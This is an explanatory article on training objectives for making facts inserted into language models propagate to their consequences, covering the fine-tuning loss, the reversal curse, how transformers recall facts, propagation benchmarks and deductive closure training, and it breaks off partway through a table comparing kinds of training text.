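# Training objectives designed to make inserted facts propagate to their consequences

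## What does it mean for an inserted fact to propagate, and why is ordinary fine-tuning not enough?

A large language model stores what it has learned about the world in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge goes out of date as governments change, people emigrate, and new products and diseases appear. Developers can update a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on text that states the new fact, or by knowledge editing, a family of techniques that compute a targeted change to some of the weights. Either way, the model usually learns to repeat the fact but often fails to use it when answering a different question whose answer depends on it.

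In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described the missing ability as propagation. An inserted fact propagates if the updated model correctly answers questions about the fact's consequences without the fact in the prompt. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several training objectives intended to achieve this (an objective, or loss, is the quantity that training minimizes). Some train the model on statements that follow from the fact. Others train it to imitate how it behaves when the fact is in the prompt. Still others learn the update rule itself or act directly on the model's internal states.

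### One fact and what follows from it

Ines Okafor is an invented novelist. Until now she has been a citizen of Portugal, and the inserted fact is that she is a citizen of Japan. Papers on knowledge editing write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Ines Okafor, country of citizenship, Japan). Suppose the model already knows that she comes from Porto and wrote a novel called *Low Tide Accounts*. After a successful update it should behave like this:

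- **Paraphrase.** "Ines Okafor holds the nationality of which country?" Japan.
- **Reversal.** "Which novelist from Porto became a citizen of Japan?" Ines Okafor.
- **Two-hop question, inserted fact first.** "What is the capital of the country Ines Okafor is a citizen of?" Tokyo, where the old answer was Lisbon. Japan is the bridge entity: the question depends on it and never names it.
- **Two-hop question, inserted fact last.** "The author of *Low Tide Accounts* is a citizen of which country?" Japan.
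- **Facts that must stay put.** She still comes from Porto, Lisbon is still the capital of Portugal, and other Portuguese novelists are still Portuguese. How well such facts survive is the update's locality, which some papers call specificity.

The two-hop questions are not equally good evidence. The answer to the one about the novel is "Japan", the word that training taught the model to produce, so a model that has merely become prone to saying "Japan" can get it right by luck. That tendency would not lead it to answer "Tokyo". Questions like the one about Tokyo, in which the inserted object serves only as the link between the two hops, are bridge questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the two cases for this sort of comparison, using 240 questions with the edited fact in the first hop and 359 with it in the second.

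Some consequences are only probable. Ines Okafor's citizenship makes it more likely that she speaks Japanese, but does not guarantee it. Some of the tests below require this looser kind of inference, so a model can fail them without contradicting the inserted facts.

### What the fine-tuning loss asks for

Fine-tuning starts from a text f, say "Ines Okafor is a citizen of Japan". The model reads f as a string of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, write the standard loss as the negative log-probability of the text. Spelled out token by token, with θ for the weights, it is:

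L(θ) = −log p_θ(f) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The last term, −log p_θ(Japan | Ines Okafor is a citizen of), contains the new fact. If the model initially gives "Japan" a probability of 2%, this term is about 3.9. At 99%, it is about 0.01. Training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the total.

The sum has no term for "Tokyo". Training affects "Tokyo" only as a possible next token after "Ines Okafor is a citizen of", and there it pushes the wrong way. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so raising the probability of "Japan" leaves less for all the other tokens combined. (The derivative of the last term with respect to the model's raw score for a token v is p(v) − 1 if v is "Japan" and p(v) otherwise, so a step of training raises the score for "Japan" and lowers all the others, including the score for "Tokyo".) The prompt "The capital of the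 country Ines Okafor is a citizen of is" doesn't appear in the sum, so a model that completes it with "Lisbon" incurs no penalty.

This doesn't prove that fine-tuning cannot propagate a fact. Every prompt runs through the same weights, so a change made for one prompt affects others, and might affect them correctly. But many settings of the weights bring the loss close to zero. With some, the model treats Ines Okafor as Japanese in every context, while with others it says "Japan" after a few word strings and otherwise behaves as before. The loss is equally low in both cases, and once it is low, training barely changes the weights. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, argue that this is why some of their fine-tuned models stopped improving when they had near-perfect recall but still got two-hop questions wrong.

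The starkest case is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. When both the training sentence and the question put the description first, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training sentence put the name first and the question gave the description, it scored 0.0%, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. The failure persisted with more data, in other model families, and after training on further facts shown in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern.

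The form of the loss helps explain this. In "Ines Okafor is a citizen of Japan" the name comes first, so the loss has no term for predicting "Ines Okafor" from earlier tokens that include "Japan". Paraphrases that keep this order add no such term, and all the paraphrases in the experiment kept it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found exceptions to the curse, in which fine-tuned models managed reversals that were part of a larger structure of knowledge. But *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) still lists strict reversals among its difficult cases.

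### The same fact in the prompt

Much of the difficulty goes away when the fact is stated in the prompt. Given "Ines Okafor is a citizen of Japan. The capital of the country Ines Okafor is a citizen of is", a competent model continues with "Tokyo" without any change to its weights. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model can also infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt.

Onoe and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on Wikipedia sentences about entities too new to appear in the model's training data. They hid a few words of each sentence and computed the model's perplexity on them. A perplexity of 39 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 39 tokens. GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, started at 38.8. Fine-tuning it on a one-sentence definition of the entity lowered perplexity to 36.8, while putting the same definition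 in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. Putting a randomly chosen entity's definition in the prompt instead raised perplexity to 55.1, so the gain from prompting came from the definition's content rather than the extra text.

Fine-tuning did better on a subset where the hidden words occur verbatim in the definition. Perplexity there fell from 21.1 to 12.1, as one would expect from a loss that rewards repeating the training sentence. Prompting still did much better, at 3.2. These models are small and old, so the absolute numbers are not a guide to current ones, but the advantage of prompting over fine-tuning has held up better. Lampinen and colleagues gave larger pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that learning from the prompt can generalise more flexibly.

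In the Okafor case, the model can already recall that Tokyo is the capital of Japan and combine that with a statement about her citizenship in the prompt. Fine-tuning puts the new fact in the weights without making it usable for this inference. Leaving the fact in the prompt avoids the problem, but a longer prompt takes more computation at every use, and Onoe and colleagues reject prompting as a general solution because it scales poorly to many new entities.

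### How a transformer recalls a fact about someone

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a given token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write what a layer does as a sum:

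new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the prompt. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately, and earlier research identified MLPs as a store of factual knowledge. The model predicts the next word from the final hidden state of the last token.

Geva and colleagues studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". In the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name, whether or not those attributes are relevant to the prompt. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention at that last token extracts the attribute that fits the relation, here "Apple". To test this, they blocked attention from the last token to the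 subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They also translated the hidden state at the subject's last token into vocabulary words, and nearly half of the top 50 were related to the subject.

An entity representation is the hidden state at the tokens that name or describe an entity, which later computation uses to retrieve facts about that entity. Before the update, the representation at the name "Ines Okafor" would encode something like "novelist", "Porto" and "Portugal".

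Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) qualify this account in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the entity's tokens before the model can give the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked. If Ines Okafor's Portuguese citizenship can be retrieved through an alternative set, an update could change the main set and leave the old answer available through the other.

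Two-hop questions add a step. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In the early layers, the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" comes to encode the bridge entity, John Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions. They could decode the bridge entity there in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it went on to answer correctly. The final answer, Yoko Ono, appears only in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. If the bridge entity emerges too late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge for the second hop. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied a late hidden state back into an earlier layer. This is a form of activation patching, which moves a hidden state from one place or run to another to see whether the output changes. For up to 66% of the questions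 that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

There is also direct evidence that models use the bridge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route through Texas, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which route produced it.

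This suggests why the prompt works so well. When the prompt includes "Japan", the early layers can add everything they store about the country, including Tokyo, to that token's hidden state. After fine-tuning, the input has no such token, so the model must form a representation of Japan from her name early enough to use it in the second hop.

### Two readings of a right answer

Suppose some new training method gets the model to answer "Tokyo". Two quite different things may have happened inside.

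The update may have changed an entity representation. In that case, the hidden state that forms at "Ines Okafor" now encodes Japan instead of Portugal, and the model will answer any question that depends on that state accordingly. This includes questions outside the training data, such as which currency her country uses or which side of the road its people drive on.

Or the update may have enlarged prompt coverage, the set of questions and wordings the model has trained on directly, together with their close paraphrases. In that case the model has learned "Tokyo" as a separate answer to the capital question, in much the same way as it learned "Japan" for the citizenship question. It will still say that the currency is the euro unless some training text dealt with the currency. This is a serious possibility for any method that generates a lot of extra text about the fact, because that text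 may well contain the test questions in slightly different words.

These need not exclude each other, and it is only roughly true that a model uses the same representation of an entity for every question. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and replaced one entity in a question with another, such as the software library SLIB with the programming tool JDeveloper. They recorded how the hidden states changed halfway through the layers, added that change to a different question about SLIB, and compared the result with the effect of actually replacing the entity in that question. In small Qwen and Llama models, the transplanted change reduced prediction error by 45% and 49% compared with predicting no change. Most of what carried over was a shift common to both questions. The part specific to each question's relation did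 not transfer reliably in these models. An update could therefore really change the model's representation of Ines Okafor and still carry over to some questions better than others.

It also matters whether training changed the representation of the subject or of the bridge. The subject's representation forms at "Ines Okafor", while the bridge's forms where the prompt describes "her country" and should look like Japan. In the wording that Biran and colleagues used, the describing phrase ends with the subject's name, so both representations sit on the same token at different depths. Training might alter the subject's hidden state just enough for the model to answer "Japan" to a citizenship question, while "her country" still resolves to Portugal, or resolves to Japan too late to be useful. Training on the capital question might instead attach Tokyo directly to Ines Okafor, without going through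 Japan. The model would then get the capital right and the currency wrong.

Reversal is a special case because the question "Which novelist from Porto became a citizen of Japan?" does not contain her name, so the model never computes a hidden state at her name while reading it. A model could pass every other test on the list and fail this one, and we would learn little from the failure about whether her representation had changed.

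### The test sets

Besides the reversal test of Berglund and colleagues, four test sets recur in this literature.

**Entity Inferences**, which Onoe and colleagues wrote by hand, has 170 multiple-choice fill-in-the-blank sentences about 85 entities. The inserted text is a definition, such as one introducing *Dracula* as a horror drama series. Explicit items test something the definition states, like the genre, while implicit items require a little common sense, such as choosing "scared" to complete "Dracula makes me".

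**Entity Cloze by Date** (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains about 35,000 Wikipedia sentences on 2,106 entities that originated between 2017 and 2021. Each sentence has a short span hidden after the entity's name, and the score is the model's perplexity on that span. The dates let researchers pick entities that a model cannot have seen, which is why Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) moved to entities from 2022 in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*.

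*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that chain two to four facts and whose answers must change after an edit. For example, if an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must change too. One part of the dataset has 9,218 instances built on counterfactual edits, and another has 1,868 built on real changes between 2021 and 2023.

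**RippleEdits**, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, covers close to 5,000 edits, with around 20 to 25 queries for most of them. The queries fall into six types:

| Query type | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Generalization | Facts that follow from the logic of the relation | If Prince has a new sibling, that person's sibling is Prince |
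| Compositionality I | A two-hop question through the inserted object | The capital of Ines Okafor's country is Tokyo |
| Compositionality II | A two-hop question that starts from another entity and arrives at the subject | The author of *Low Tide Accounts* is a citizen of Japan |
| Subject Aliasing | The same fact under another name for the subject | "I. M. Okafor" is a citizen of Japan |
| Preservation | Other objects of the same relation survive | If she also held a Brazilian passport, she still does |
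| Relation Specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject survive | She comes from Porto |

Preservation and Relation Specificity measure locality, and the other four measure whether the new fact carries over to other questions. These four vary widely in difficulty. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, accuracy on Subject Aliasing never fell below 86.8%, while one editing method scored 5.5% on Logical Generalization for edits about popular entities.

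## How does deductive closure training work, and what did it achieve?

The fine-tuning loss for "Ines Okafor is a citizen of Japan" has no term for "Tokyo". One remedy is to add such terms by writing out consequences of the fact and training the model on them too. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had the model generate the consequences itself. They reasoned that language models are imperfect at assessing isolated facts but fairly reliable at identifying how one statement bears on another. A model that cannot give Charlie Chaplin's age at death may answer correctly if the prompt includes the years of his life, 1889 to 1977. Deductive closure training (DCT) does this kind of reasoning in advance and then fine-tunes the model on the results, so that it can later give the same answers without the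 prompt.

### Coherent, complete and closed

Akyürek and colleagues describe their goal through the probabilities that a model assigns to statements. A model is coherent if any statements P and Q to which it assigns high probability are logically compatible. It is complete if, whenever it assigns high probability to P and P implies Q, it also assigns high probability to Q. A model with both properties is closed under deduction. (The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them.)

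If a model has just learned that Ines Okafor is now a citizen of Japan, and it knows that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, it should give a high probability to "The capital of the country Ines Okafor is a citizen of is Tokyo". If it gives that sentence a low probability, it is incomplete. If it still gives a high probability to the same sentence ending in "Lisbon", it is also incoherent. Completeness requires facts to propagate to all their consequences, which is hard to achieve, and DCT only approximates it.

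### From a seed document to a training set

The procedure starts from a seed document s, which in these experiments is a single statement or question. The seed may come from a trusted source, from someone who wants to insert a new fact, or from the model.

First, the researchers prompt the model with s and one to five worked examples, and ask for statements that s implies. A second prompt asks for statements that contradict s. This gives a set of related documents:

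R = I ∪ C ∪ {s}

The model samples each implication in I from p_LM(· | pr_imp, s) and each contradiction in C from p_LM(· | pr_con, s). Here p_LM is the model's probability distribution over text, and pr_imp and pr_con are the prompts for generating implications and contradictions.

The model can then double-check each generated statement against the seed by writing a short discussion and judging whether the seed really implies or contradicts the statement. Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 generated statements by hand and judged 74 of them valid. The double-check kept 33, of which 27 were valid. This raised the share of valid statements from 74% to 82%, but it discarded 47 valid statements along with 20 invalid ones.

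Next, the model scores every statement for truth, one at a time and with the seed included. The prompt shows a few labelled examples, such as "World War II began in 1965" with the label "false", and the score comes from the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word, rescaled to add up to one. Write tⱼ = 1 if statement rⱼ gets the label "true" and tⱼ = 0 if it gets "false". A full set of labels T then has the probability

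p(T | R) = Πⱼ p_LM(tⱼ | rⱼ)

Some sets of labels make no logical sense. The function c(T) equals 1 if the labels respect every implication and contradiction, and 0 if they break any. The method picks the most probable labelling among those that pass:

T* = argmax_T c(T) · p(T | R)

Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true, choosing weights θ to maximise

Σⱼ tⱼ log p_LM(rⱼ)

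This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the sign reversed, and a statement labelled false is left out of the sum. For fact-checking tasks, the false statements are instead used in requests to verify a statement, with "False" as the answer. The only new part of DCT is therefore how it chooses the training text.

### A selection worked through

Suppose the model has generated the seed "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" and scores it 0.4. It scores an implication, "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji", 0.3, and a contradiction, "Meiji's son became emperor after him", 0.9. Three statements allow eight labellings:

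| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Consistent? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | yes | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012 |
| true | true | true | no | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108 |
| true | false | true | no | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 |
| true | false | false | no | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028 |
| false | false | true | yes | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 |
| false | true | true | yes | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.162 |
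| false | false | false | yes | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.042 |
| false | true | false | yes | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 |

If the seed is true, only one labelling of the other statements is consistent, and it scores 0.012. If the seed is false, all four labellings are consistent, because false statements can have true implications (this one implies "Japan once had an emperor"). The best of those four scores 0.378, so the method labels the seed false and trains on the contradiction instead.

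With these numbers, each statement gets the label it would have received on its own. The constraint changes the result if the model scores the seed at 0.6. The only consistent labelling that marks the seed true then scores 0.018, and the best one that marks it false scores 0.252, so the method rejects the seed even though the model rated it more likely true than false. With these two neighbours, the method would accept the seed only if the model scored it above about 0.95.

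The formula also constrains the generated statements only when the seed is true. Each must then take the label that the seed dictates, whereas if the seed is false, each can take whichever label is likelier. A generated statement can therefore cause a seed to be labeled false, but it can never cause a seed that starts below 0.5 to be labeled true. Even one invalid implication with a low score can cause a true seed to be labeled false, which is a good reason to double-check implications before selecting.

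### What is left of this when the seed is a new fact

To insert a fact, Akyürek and colleagues fix the seed's label as true, so every implication must be true and every contradiction false. They don't use the model's own truth scores, because a model that has learned that Ines Okafor is Portuguese would give the new statement a low score. The selection step only discards generated statements that are inconsistent with the seed, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the seed and the remaining implications.

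For knowledge updates, DCT fine-tunes a model on a fact together with text the model wrote when that fact was in its prompt. Later work has kept this simpler approach. For example, *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains on implications the model writes in response to a prompt copied unchanged from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025).

### What the proposition proves

It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on its own output. Akyürek and colleagues give conditions under which it must. Their analysis deals with questions and answers: the model generates a seed question q₀ with an answer a₀, then generates a related question q and answers it with the seed pair in the prompt. Let a₀* be the correct answer to q₀ and a* the correct answer to q. Proposition 1 assumes, for a particular question q:

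1. p(a₀* | q, q₀) ≥ p*. In the cases where q came up during generation, the model had answered the seed question correctly with probability at least p*.
2. E[p_LM(a* | q, q₀, a₀*)] ≥ p_LM(a* | q) / p*, averaging over the seed questions that could have led to q. A correct seed pair in the prompt multiplies the chance of a correct answer by at least 1/p* on average.

Under these conditions, training raises the probability of the correct answer to q. A model trained to convergence on this data gives each answer to q the average probability it had during generation. Counting only the cases in which the seed answer was correct gives a lower bound on this average for the correct answer. That bound is at least p* times the average in condition 2, and so at least p_LM(a* | q). The new probability is strictly higher if the inequality in condition 2 is strict. For example, if the model answers seed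 questions correctly 80% of the time, and a correct seed pair raises its chance of answering q correctly from 40% to 60%, then after training that chance is at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

The proposition covers a minimal version of unsupervised DCT, with one implication per seed, no consistency check, as many seeds as needed, and training to convergence. The experiments differ on most of these points. The proposition also doesn't cover inserting facts, where the seed comes from outside the model and, in a benchmark of counterfactual edits, is deliberately false.

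The argument can be adapted to an inserted fact by replacing the seed pair with the fact and setting p* to 1. Condition 2 is then that the model answers q better with the fact in its prompt, and the conclusion is that after training it also answers q better without the fact there. This doesn't prove that the fact propagates to questions the model never generated, because the averaging step requires q itself to appear in the generated data, with answers to train on. The argument shows only that training on good answers to a question improves the answer to that question, which is prompt coverage.

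### Fact-checking

All the experiments used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, so the comparisons between methods now matter more than the absolute figures.

CREAK is a set of claims about entities, which the model must label true or false. With a few examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B got 71.7% right. In the unsupervised form of DCT, the model wrote its own seed claims, and training on the selected implications and contradictions raised accuracy to 83.5%, or 83.7% with the double-check. Without the consistency evaluation, accuracy reached only 77.5%, which is the best evidence that the selection step improves accuracy.

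The evidence that the generated implications help is weaker. Training only on the seed claims that the model already rated likely gave 80.0% accuracy, not significantly below the best result. Some of the improvement over prompting may come from practice, because the training examples involve the same true-or-false task as the test. When the researchers generated text from the unlabelled test claims, training on merely related claims gave 84.5%. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, and using the double-check to remove the bad ones raised it to 85.5%.

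The pattern was similar with 20 labelled claims. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.2%, DCT 80.6%, and DCT with the double-check 81.7%. Combining those claims with the self-generated data gave 84.9%.

CREAK also has a contrast set of 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as that Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The prompted model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. DCT cut this incoherence to 19.2% and raised the share of pairs with both labels correct from 36.8% to 49.6%. Training on seeds alone again did nearly as well, at 20.4% and 47.6%. Training on contradictions without implications gave the fewest incoherent pairs, 12.0%.

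### Multi-hop questions after an update

MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues' test in which answers depend on chains of facts, is more relevant to propagation. Akyürek and colleagues used its counterfactual edits as seeds to generate statements, turned these into question–answer pairs, and trained on the pairs for 30 passes with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

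Deductive closure training was tested with two prompts for generating implications. One asks the model directly what follows from a claim. The other asks it to list related facts and then combine them with the claim, producing what the paper calls correlative implications. In the paper's example, the claim is that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia. The related facts cover Russia's language, leader, continents, capital and currency, and the implications include "The capital of Stephen Hawking's home country is Moscow."

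The table gives accuracy in percent for different numbers of simultaneous edits:

| Method | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo (retrieval) | 15.3 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT (weight editing) | 11.1 | 11.7 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| DCT, plain implications | 20.0 | 20.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
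| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7 | 29.4 | 25.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0 | 35.6 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

MeLLo leaves the weights unchanged and looks up new facts in an external memory. MEMIT computes changes to the MLP weights in several layers. DCT with correlative implications beat both at every size and beat fine-tuning by a wide margin.

The 41.7% rests on very little data. Each edit comes with three test questions, so a run with 10 edits has about 30, and each question counts for more than three percentage points. The three questions are also rewordings of one another, as *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) notes, so such a run has closer to ten independent items. Averaging over three runs helps, but the standard errors at this size are still 5.0 points for correlative implications and 6.7 for both kinds together. A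 lead for either of those two variants in any one column is therefore weak evidence that it works better.

The decline from 41.7% to 12.3% is too large for noise of that size to explain. Faults in the benchmark explain part of it. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited the counterfactual set and found that in a random draw of 1,000 edited cases, 192 had answers made wrong by another case's edit, compared with only 8 at 100 cases. But if DCT had scored nothing on those 192 cases and kept its 41.7% on the other 808, it would still have reached about 34%. Prompt coverage doesn't obviously explain the decline either, since the generated text about Ines Okafor should cover the same share of questions about her however many other facts are inserted with it. More likely, the updates interfere with one another in the weights. Akyürek and colleagues did not test this, and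 they ran the 1,000-edit condition only once.

The same audit found that 2,830 of the 9,218 counterfactual cases have questions with a hop missing. One case is supposed to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings ask about Mohler's own. A sound method can't give the answers the benchmark expects to such questions, so these errors lower every method's score, especially those of the better methods. On a repaired version of a 3,000-case subset, MeLLo's score rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%, while a stronger retrieval method's rose from 36.1% to 57.4%.

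The comparison with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as it would with the fact in the prompt, is indirect. Akyürek and colleagues credit the baseline to Padmanabhan and colleagues, but the row in the table is plain fine-tuning on text that the model wrote as a continuation of the edit. They also tried distillation itself and found that it did worse on MQuAKE, but gave no figures. MEMIT's score depends heavily on the set-up. In *ACE* (2025), with worked examples in the prompt, MEMIT averaged 38.6% on the 3,000-case subset with GPT-J and 18.7% with Qwen3-8B. Plain fine-tuning scored only 3.5% and 2.2% there, so its failure on these questions is a more robust result than MEMIT's score.

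Akyürek and colleagues evaluated the updated models only on the multi-hop questions, so they did not measure locality. This gap matters because much of what DCT trained on did not follow from the edits. In their own annotations, 30% of the plain implications and 36% of the correlative ones were strict logical implications, though 78% and 69% were at least plausible. For example, when given the edit that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model wrote that Billups was born in Finland. Training on that sentence overwrites his birthplace, which the edit gave no reason to change.

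### Reversal

For the reversal curse, Akyürek and colleagues used their general-purpose implication prompt from the CREAK experiments, with no examples aimed at the benchmark. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on questions in the trained order, then in the reverse order:

| Order in training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on continuations | DCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child to parent | 95.3 / 2.2 | 57.3 / 7.1 | 87.9 / 48.3 |
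| Person to description | 83.7 / 3.7 | 54.3 / 27.0 | 81.3 / 10.7 |
| Description to person | 99.7 / 3.0 | 99.3 / 1.0 | 99.7 / 15.7 |

After deductive closure training (DCT) on sentences like "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name Karen Lawrence's child far more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains on descriptions were much smaller, and in the person-to-description set, fine-tuning on continuations did better than DCT. Each description set has 300 test items, but in the design by Berglund and colleagues these cover only 30 invented facts, with 10 prompts each. Guessing a name at random would score 3.3%, and the rise from 3.7% to 10.7% is equivalent to about two more facts.

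Here Akyürek and colleagues measured how often the generated text contained the reversed statement. The model reversed 22% of the child-to-parent statements, 6% of those that put the person first and 43% of those that put the description first. Reverse accuracy doesn't follow these percentages closely, although one might expect it to if DCT taught the model only what the generated text covered. In the description-to-person set, 43% coverage gave only 15.7% accuracy, partly because the reverse question there asks for the description and the scoring requires it word for word. Berglund and colleagues found producing descriptions harder even without a reversal, with GPT-3 scoring 50.0% on descriptions in the trained order.

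Child-to-parent accuracy, however, was 48.3%, more than double the 22% of statements that the model reversed. If the annotated sample is representative, many correct answers therefore concerned pairs with no reversed statement in training. The model may have generalised, learning from some reversed examples to reverse others, although Berglund and colleagues included facts in both orders for that purpose and saw no benefit. The results may differ because these families are real. Llama-2 could have seen them in its original training, and a shared surname is a strong hint once the model has learned that such questions call for the name of a child. The invented people in the other two sets offer no such help, and the gains there were small.

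### Why the list of consequences stays incomplete

Deductive closure training falls short of the full closure its name suggests. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that they generated only a single layer of implications, while MQuAKE's chains contain up to four facts. The number of consequences grows quickly with depth. If ten relations lead on from every entity, there are ten consequences one step past Japan, a hundred at two steps and a thousand at three. Cohen and colleagues say that even their own test set, RippleEdits, covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences.

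Akyürek and colleagues suggest generating further layers of statements, but errors would then build up. If 74% of the statements generated at each step were valid, the rate in their hand-checked sample, and errors were independent, only about 55% of two-step chains would be valid throughout.

Some edits have no definite list of consequences to aim for. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, or both Canadian, and neither conclusion follows logically from the edit. The consequences also depend on what else the model takes to be true, so two models could properly draw different conclusions from the same edit. *EVEDIT* (2024) proves that if an editor keeps any knowledge that contradicts the new fact, the deductive closure includes every statement, since anything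 follows from a contradiction. Closure is therefore a sensible target only once the old fact and its consequences are gone, and DCT has no separate step for removing them when it inserts a fact. Training on "Tokyo" makes "Lisbon" a less likely answer to the same question, but it may not change the model's answers to other questions that depend on Portugal.

If nobody can list all of a fact's consequences, DCT can fully propagate the fact only if training on some consequences makes the model answer correctly about the rest. Training would have that effect if it changed how the model represents the entity, but not if it only covered more prompts.

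The MQuAKE results fit either account. The jump from 20.0% to 41.7% at ten edits came from changing the prompt, and the new prompt's examples are structured like the test questions. Every implication in the correlative example goes through Russia to another fact about the country, while most in the plain example stop at Russia or repeat the claim. MQuAKE has only 37 kinds of relation, so a few well-chosen examples can cover much of the test. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem for the reversal benchmark, where they expect that a tailored version of DCT "could trivially re-generate all the test examples". They therefore kept the prompt general there, and the gains on invented people were modest. However, the model wrote its MQuAKE training text without seeing the test questions and had to supply the right capital or language for each new entity, which is a useful ability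 even if the entity representation stays the same.

To tell the accounts apart, we would need to know which test questions had a counterpart in the generated text and how the model did on the rest. Akyürek and colleagues report a single accuracy for each number of edits, without separating bridge questions from questions whose answer is the inserted object. They did not examine hidden states.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, Xu (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model write its own training answers about two invented rules for a fictional battery. In one condition the model wrote them with only the rules in its prompt, and in the other it also saw a worked solution. After training, with the rules removed, both versions scored 87.5% on the practised type of question with new numbers. On problems that required applying the same rule twice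 in a row, which no training question did, the rules-only version scored 58.3% and the worked-solution version 23.6%. So training on self-written text can carry over to uses the text never covered, but how far it does can depend on details whose effects don't show up in accuracy on the practised questions. Xu's model could reason at length before answering, which makes chaining easier than in a direct answer.

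## What happens when a model trains on implications it or another model has written?

Deductive closure training changes the training text but not the fine-tuning loss. Several later methods do the same, and they differ mainly in which model writes the text, what prompt it is given, and which questions researchers use to test the updated model. Those choices affect how much of a good score could be explained by the prompts having covered the test questions.

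### What each kind of text covers

Suppose the inserted fact is again that Ines Okafor is now a citizen of Japan. Researchers have tried roughly these kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Example | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Ines Okafor holds Japanese nationality." | Her citizenship | Her country's capital and currency, and the reversal |
| Reversal | "One novelist with Japanese citizenship is Ines Okafor." | Which novelist became Japanese | Her country's capital and currency |
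| Free implication | "The capital of Ines Okafor's country is Tokyo." | The capital | The currency, unless another implication mentions it |
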